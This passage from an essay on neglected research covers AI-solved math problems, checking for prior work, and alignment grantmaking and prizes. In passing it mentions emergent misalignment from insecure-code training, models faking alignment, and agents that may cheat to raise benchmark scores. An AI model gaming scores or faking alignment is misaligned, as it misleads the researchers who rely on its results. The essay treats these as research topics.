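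### Four thousand problems in mathematics

Mathematics has far more open problems than alignment, and a proof is either correct or not. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on about 9% of them (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions, or about 6% of the problems the model tried, and another 27% are solutions of special cases. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

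*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000 per result.

Knowing how many problems the model tried makes these results much more informative. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about reports of AI solving open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The figure of 4,000 still leaves some doubt about the success rate, which depends on how OpenAI chose the problems.

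Some of the solutions were important. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which would make it similar to Swanson's fish oil finding, where the pieces had been published but nobody had combined them. But the proof is 199 pages long and OpenAI did not produce it with its standard procedure, so it was hardly an easy step that mathematicians had neglected.

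Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 closely studied problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best model solved 3% and the others solved none. The models had to write each proof in a form that a computer could check, which is harder than finding an argument.

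Bloom says many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems that had been the subject of many papers.

### Problems that someone had already solved

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind agent on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). A checking program picked out 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these: 137 were wrong, 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading of the question or a faulty version of it, and only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

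Eight of those 13 problems already had a published solution. The agent found five of the solutions in the literature and worked out the other three itself before anyone noticed they had been published. One of the three was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A remark in a 1981 paper had settled another, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question. Counting that problem as open until 2025 would overstate how long it went unsolved by more than forty years.

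Mathematicians believed that nobody had solved these problems when somebody had, which is the reverse of the mistake that alignment researchers supposedly make. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that, as a result, some mathematicians worked to prove what others had already proved, and it lists ten more Erdős problems for which GPT-5 located published solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) adds that the website changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier.

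The two searches together found published solutions to 18 different problems, about 2.5% of a list of roughly 700. The true share could be higher, since neither search would have found everything. Eight in 13 is not a good estimate of that share, because a problem with a published solution is easier for an agent to settle.

Feng and colleagues spent longer checking whether solutions were new than whether they were correct. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but they ended with five, three of which settled only part of a problem. Their experts thought none of the five was worth a research paper. They concluded that these problems had remained open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them.

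The five solutions therefore support two opposing views. Easy problems did go unsolved for years on a public list, but few people wanted the answers to most of them, which supports the argument that work is usually left undone for a reason. The famous problems that later models solved do not fit that argument, because many mathematicians had wanted the answers and failed to find them.

### A better searcher and a cheaper one

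Feng and colleagues' agent found new solutions, full or partial, to 0.7% of its problems in December 2025. OpenAI's model reported results on about 9% of its problems ten months later. The problem sets were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a large part of the increase must come from better models, because mathematicians' ability to spot easy problems did not change nearly that much in ten months. A successful search can mean that people overlooked something easy, or that the searcher could do something people found hard.

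The solutions can help distinguish these possibilities. The two-stage training method that scored 0.68 needed only ordinary fine-tuning, and a promising school pupil could solve something very like the olympiad problem, so people could have found both with little effort. The 199-page proof would probably have taken more, as would a training method that took an agent dozens of attempts to get right. A cleaner test would give researchers the same number of attempts and the same feedback as the agents, which neither alignment study did.

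Automated search makes it worthwhile to run some experiments that would not justify a person's time. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computers that trained the models. Eight hours of work therefore cost $1,200 for a person and about $32 for an agent, so an eight-hour experiment with a result worth $500 would be worth running only with an agent. Finding such a result is weaker evidence that the field overlooked something than finding one that would have justified a person's time. The time such an experiment has gone undone should be counted from when agents became able to run it.

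Each of these searches also had a way to judge its answers. The alignment agents had benchmark scores, and experts or a computer could check the mathematical answers. Much alignment research has no such measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it. The insecure-code experiment is an example. Before February 2025, an agent trying to raise a secure-programming score would have had no reason to ask the model what it would do as ruler of the world. Such a search can find a better fix for a known problem, but it can't show how many unknown problems researchers are missing.

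None of these studies asked researchers whether they had assumed that someone else had done the work. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' approaches to fail, but that is different from believing that someone had already tried them, and it may simply have been their own judgement. The mathematics website listed its problems as unsolved, so its readers had no reason to think that someone had already solved them.

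The agents left good ideas untried even when they could see one another's work. When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own directions and share findings on a forum, most of them crowded into a few directions, such as having a model learn from its own answers. Assigning each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a higher final score. Chen and colleagues saw no such benefit from giving five agents different human ideas to start from, so how much crowding hurts seems to depend on the problem. Copies of one language model are probably more alike than human researchers are, but their behaviour shows that a group can neglect productive directions without falsely believing that someone has already explored them.

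## What this means for choosing projects and making grants

A researcher with an idea for a simple experiment doesn't need to know why the field leaves such experiments undone. She needs a rough idea of how many people have tried hers and what happened when they did. A few days of checking will often be enough:

1. Search under other names, and in older and neighbouring fields. One early group working on sparse autoencoders searched for "sparse coding" and missed half a dozen relevant papers on sparse networks. A language model can help, because she can describe the experiment without knowing what earlier researchers called it.
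2. Ask the people most likely to have tried it, such as the authors of the closest paper and whoever released the model or tool that the experiment needs. Researchers are much more likely to tell a colleague about a null result than to post it as a preprint.
3. Ask about failures as well as successes, and get the details. "We tried that and it didn't work" may mean two afternoons with a model too weak to show the effect. In the Othello case, the detail that mattered was which labels the first team had used.
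4. Compare the cost of further checking with the cost of running the experiment, and stop checking once no likely answer would change the decision.

If someone tells her that the experiment must have been done already, she should ask who did it. If they can't name anyone, they are probably just making the efficiency assumption.

### A $5,000 experiment

Suppose the experiment costs $5,000 and the result is worth $100,000 if the idea works and nothing if it doesn't. In the earlier calculation, an idea with no published result had a 27% chance of working if hardly anyone had tried it, and a 2.5% chance if about four people probably had. At 27%, the average return is $27,000. At 2.5%, it is $2,500, so half the money is lost on average. The experiment breaks even at 5%, which under the same assumptions means about three expected attempts, so whether it is worth running depends on how many others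 have actually tried it.

If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, running the experiment without checking gains her $9,750 on average. If she could find out which case she is in and run it only in the good one, she would gain $11,000 on average. Finding out is therefore worth $1,250 to her, or about eight hours' work at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers.

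She can't learn the answer for certain, but she can get close by asking a few well-chosen people. Suppose the ten people best placed to run the experiment are each ten times as likely to have tried it as the average researcher. In the bad case, each has a 20% chance of having tried it, so the chance that all ten say no is only 11%. In the good case, that chance is 90%. Ten honest noes would make her about 89% sure of the good case and raise her overall estimate of success from about 15% to about 24%. She would learn very little from asking ten people chosen at random.

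If the experiment cost only $500, it would be worth running even at 2.5%. She should do a quick search to make sure nobody has published the result, then just run it.

These figures leave out the value of a published failure. If she publishes hers and saves one other person from spending $5,000 on the same attempt, the expected benefit at 2.5% rises to about $7,400, and the experiment is worth running. But that saving goes to someone else, as may most of the $100,000. Even at 27%, she would lose money by paying for the experiment herself unless at least 19% of its value came back to her, which is one reason to have funders.

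### Matching the remedy to the cause

Funders need to know why experiments go undone. A list of open problems could help researchers who wrongly believe the work is finished, where a salary would not, but it won't help those who already know what is undone and have no time to do it.

| Why the experiment is undone | What a funder can pay for | What should happen if the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
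| People believe someone has done it | A registry of work in progress, and publication of negative results | Someone starts soon after the registry lists it as open |
| Too few people | Salaries and mentoring | Lists of open problems turn over faster as people arrive |
| Too little reward | Replication grants and prizes | People who already knew of the experiment run it |
| Effort goes to the wrong problems | Several years' support without a demand for quick results | People stay on hard problems they would have left |
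| Nobody has thought of it | Open calls, and time to explore | Results appear that were on nobody's list |

The cheapest remedies are those that correct researchers' false belief that someone has already done an experiment. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen elsewhere* suggests that AI could do most of the work to keep a registry of research questions up to date. It also raises the concern that a registry might help people who oppose the AI safety community, but suggests that restricting access could be counterproductive. To be useful for the decision above, a registry would also need to include abandoned attempts, with enough detail for readers to judge their quality.

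Publishing failures could be enough to change that decision. If researchers reported 60% of their failures instead of 20%, the 2.5% chance would become about 11%, and the $5,000 experiment would be worth running. But geneticists can already look up which genes lack papers, and they still mostly study the familiar ones. A registry is worth having because it costs little, but there is little reason to expect it to lead to many experiments.

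Support for hard problems is the most difficult remedy to get right. In a forum debate about public funding for alignment, one participant noted that France has won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, compared with 15 for the United States, and gave much of the credit to France's many permanent research posts. Others replied that mathematicians can check a proof, but nobody can easily tell whether an alignment project has made a catastrophe less likely. More money might then attract people whose work only looks like progress. If they are right, a funder that stops demanding quick results needs someone on staff who can judge the work without those results.

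### Coefficient Giving's 2025 request

Most of the money for AI safety comes from one funder. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses from public information, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas (the funder was renamed Coefficient Giving late that year). Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

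The request starred eight favourite areas, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It set a high bar for three others and advised applicants to avoid them if they had a choice. One of the three was new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, which is close to what Wentworth thinks the field neglects. So the programme mainly addressed a shortage of money and people. It did less for anyone who thinks the field is working on the wrong problems, although it invited theoretical work and some research meant to still apply beyond human-level AI.

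Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation spent $157 million on more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, and credits the request with helping. Staff had concluded that funding and talent had replaced a lack of useful research paradigms as the main bottleneck. The organisation had also funded training, including a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a programme that mentors new safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

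These figures measure how much money was granted and how many people joined, but not what anyone discovered. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) wrote that his team at Coefficient Giving had roughly tripled its staff and its grants in a year, and that he thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the smaller budget had left many good projects unfunded. But Mendel was judging his own team's grants in a post meant to recruit colleagues.

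Even after that growth, the team had only three people investigating grants. By May 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving had closed the request so that its staff could look for people to start new organisations instead. The staff had not received good applications for many of the gaps that worried them. The post says that when they hire one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

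The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes made grants for another funder, was puzzled by this because he could immediately name five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied with three possible explanations, of which only the last is a shortage of staff. Such organisations might be trying to diversify their funding, might fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for extra money, or might still be waiting for someone to investigate them.

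Limited staff also affects who can apply. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to other researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it could consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had little capacity to evaluate proposals. An outsider who notices something the experts missed is unlikely to know anyone who could nominate her.

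Researchers can misread a lack of funding as easily as a gap in the literature. If they assume that a funder has considered their topic and rejected it, they are making another version of the efficiency assumption. Mendel said that if his team isn't funding something, there is a good chance that the team hasn't had time to think about it or lacks the expertise to tell good proposals from bad.

### Experiments too small for a grant

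A $5,000 experiment costs a tenth of the smallest grant Open Philanthropy said it would typically make. Overheads partly explain this minimum. If an investigator spends 20 hours on a grant at $150 an hour, the investigation costs $3,000. That is 60% of a $5,000 grant and 0.3% of a $1 million one, so a funder short of staff will prefer the larger project.

Mendel says Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for the computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and the request became a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who later founded a company that works on proving software correct. The larger grant may well have been a better use of the money, but funders who encourage applicants to think bigger will turn some cheap experiments into large projects and leave others unfunded.

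Small funders can fill part of this gap. Manifund, an online platform where individual grantmakers make their own decisions, can pay within days. By the bulletin's estimates, it made 234 grants in 2025 from about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. But researchers can't describe an experiment in an application before they have thought of it. Betley's team, for example, would have had trouble applying for a grant to ask a code-writing model what it thought of humans. Funders can support this kind of work by funding a researcher for a year and letting her run whatever small experiments seem worthwhile.

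### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to bring in people from other fields through its Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The total available rose to £27 million, or about £450,000 per funded project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

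The projects draw on mathematics, economics and cognitive science, among other subjects. In one, economists from Yale and MIT will apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems. Drawing on other fields seems a sensible response to cases like Markov chain Monte Carlo, which physicists used for decades before Bayesian statisticians adopted it. But few of these projects are likely to be simple experiments, and AISI judged applications partly on innovation, which would count against a plain replication.

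In February 2026, AISI planned to open another round that summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI rejected more than 700 applications in the first round. Some were presumably weak, but together they must be one of the largest lists of undone alignment work. AISI could publish the titles with the applicants' permission. It could also ask the applicants in two years which projects they had carried out anyway. If most of the feasible projects were still undone, that would be good evidence that lack of money had been the obstacle.

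### A paid search for easy findings

The Inverse Scaling Prize came closest to paying people directly for findings that others had overlooked. From June to October 2022, its organisers offered prizes for important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of what usually happens. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a prize fund of up to $250,000: ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Open Philanthropy contributed $49,500.

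An entry needed at least 300 test questions and a graph showing how OpenAI's GPT-3 models did on them. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting quirks of one model family.

They received 99 submissions over two rounds, including some revisions of earlier ones, and awarded 11 third prizes. One winning task asked models for a quotation that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and write "fonder". Another asked questions such as what a beagle is not a type of, and larger models tended to overlook the "not".

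Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* says that the organisers found no robust, major problem of long-term relevance. McKenzie and colleagues add that many entries did not show well enough that failing the task would matter in the real world.

Most of the findings also changed with larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) describes a test of the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell and then rose as the models grew, and on a seventh it only improved. Some effects were fragile in other ways. One reader found that a model stopped failing one of the winning tasks when he changed "sentences" to "inputs" in the instructions.

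The prize shows that some simple experiments had been left undone and that a little money could get people to run them. The organisers paid $55,000 for 11 findings, not counting their own time. But even with $100,000 on offer, nobody submitted an important finding. This supports the view that most easy experiments left undone are minor, although the contest covered only one kind of failure and lasted four months.

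An earlier contest also drew more entries than its organisers expected. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report in *Announcement* that their AI Alignment Prize received over 40 entries in about two months. They had planned to give away $5,000 and raised the total to $15,000, shared by six winners. But prizes pay only for success, so a contestant who finds that larger models do better after all has no reason to tell anyone. Contests therefore add to the unreported failures that make it hard to know whether an experiment with no published result has been tried. Organisers could reduce this problem by publishing every entry or by paying a small amount for a well-documented failure.

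### Duplication and crowding

If more people try obvious experiments, some will do the same one, but funders can afford some duplication. In the example above, an experiment with a 27% chance of success is worth $22,000 on average after its costs. For every such experiment that would otherwise have been left undone, a funder could pay for four useless copies at $5,000 each and still come out ahead. Few copies would be completely useless, since a second team will often use a different model or different data.

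Crowding is a bigger worry, because a large funder can cause it by publishing a list. Open Philanthropy said the areas in its 2025 request were biased towards those its evaluators knew and were not meant to be the objectively most important. But one person who advises newcomers told Mendel that they use the request to get people thinking about which experiments to run. A topic can be left off the list because three or four busy people knew little about it, and newcomers may then ignore it for years.

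Funders have tried to limit this effect. The 2025 request included a call for ways of finding a model's features other than sparse autoencoders, because many people were already working on those. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists promising directions but calls the list "non-exhaustive on purpose". Funders could go further by setting aside part of the budget for proposals that fit nothing on the list and having different people judge them.

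### What neglectedness can tell a funder

*Neglectedness* is how little work a problem receives relative to its importance. Funders often consider it together with importance and tractability. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a mentoring programme in which fellows write assessments of all three for possible grants, interview outside experts, and try to interest researchers in important neglected work.

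The argument for favouring neglected problems is that work on a problem has diminishing returns. Suppose the total value of work on a problem is *V* = *k* ln *R*, where *R* is the amount of work done and *k* reflects how important and tractable the problem is. One more small unit of work is then worth about *k*/*R*. If two problems have the same *k* and one has received a tenth as much work as the other, an extra unit of work on it is worth about ten times as much.

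A headcount, however, measures only *R*. If researchers already divide their time in proportion to *k*, then *k*/*R* is the same for every problem, and the least-studied problems are no better to work on than the rest. If interpretability and model organisms had the same *k*, the conference counts of 657 and five papers, respectively, would make another paper on model organisms worth about 131 times as much as another on interpretability, but the counts alone are not a good reason to believe this.

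Evidence from genetics suggests a more modest advantage. The most-studied genes had thirteen times the attention of the least-studied and three to five times the signs of importance. If those signs are a fair measure of *k*, more work on the least-studied genes would be worth roughly two and a half to four times as much as more work on the most-studied. Neglect was therefore a useful guide, but someone who looked only at attention would have expected a factor of thirteen.

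The formula is also inaccurate when hardly anyone has worked on a problem. It assigns almost infinite value to the first hour of work, but the first researcher may spend months building tools before learning anything.

Counting the researchers on a topic can also hide neglected experiments. Many people were already working on sparse autoencoders when Wu and colleagues compared them with an ordinary prompt, and a funder who avoided the topic for that reason would have turned down a useful test. Asking who has tried a particular experiment is usually better than asking how many people work in its area.

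### Handing work to language models

Language models could do some of this searching. One proposal is to have a model read the whole LessWrong archive and pick out alignment ideas that a computer could test and score. *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* drew on a manual search of only about 200 posts. It says a post is worth bringing back to readers' attention even if there is only a 10% chance that they have forgotten it and that the person who wrote it is stuck without feedback.

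The main cost would be paying researchers to assess the ideas the model picks. Suppose the archive contains 10,000 ideas, of which 100 are valuable and undone. A model that picks 80% of these, and wrongly picks 10% of the others, will produce a list of 1,070 ideas, 80 of them good. If a researcher needs an hour to assess each idea, finding each good one takes about 13 hours, or $2,000 at $150 an hour. If the model wrongly picks only 1%, the time falls to a little over two hours. Someone would still have to check that the good ideas haven't already been done. When a Google DeepMind agent searched the Erdős problems, that kind of check took longer than checking the proofs.

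When an idea's results can be scored reliably, it makes sense to let AI agents try it, since they have already beaten human researchers on several such problems at a small fraction of the hourly cost. People still have to check whether an agent cheated and whether raising the score made the model worse at something else.

Researchers would then have more time for problems without a score, and they could usefully create new scores. Once Betley's team had written its eight questions, anyone with an agent could look for ways to make a model give fewer misaligned answers to them.
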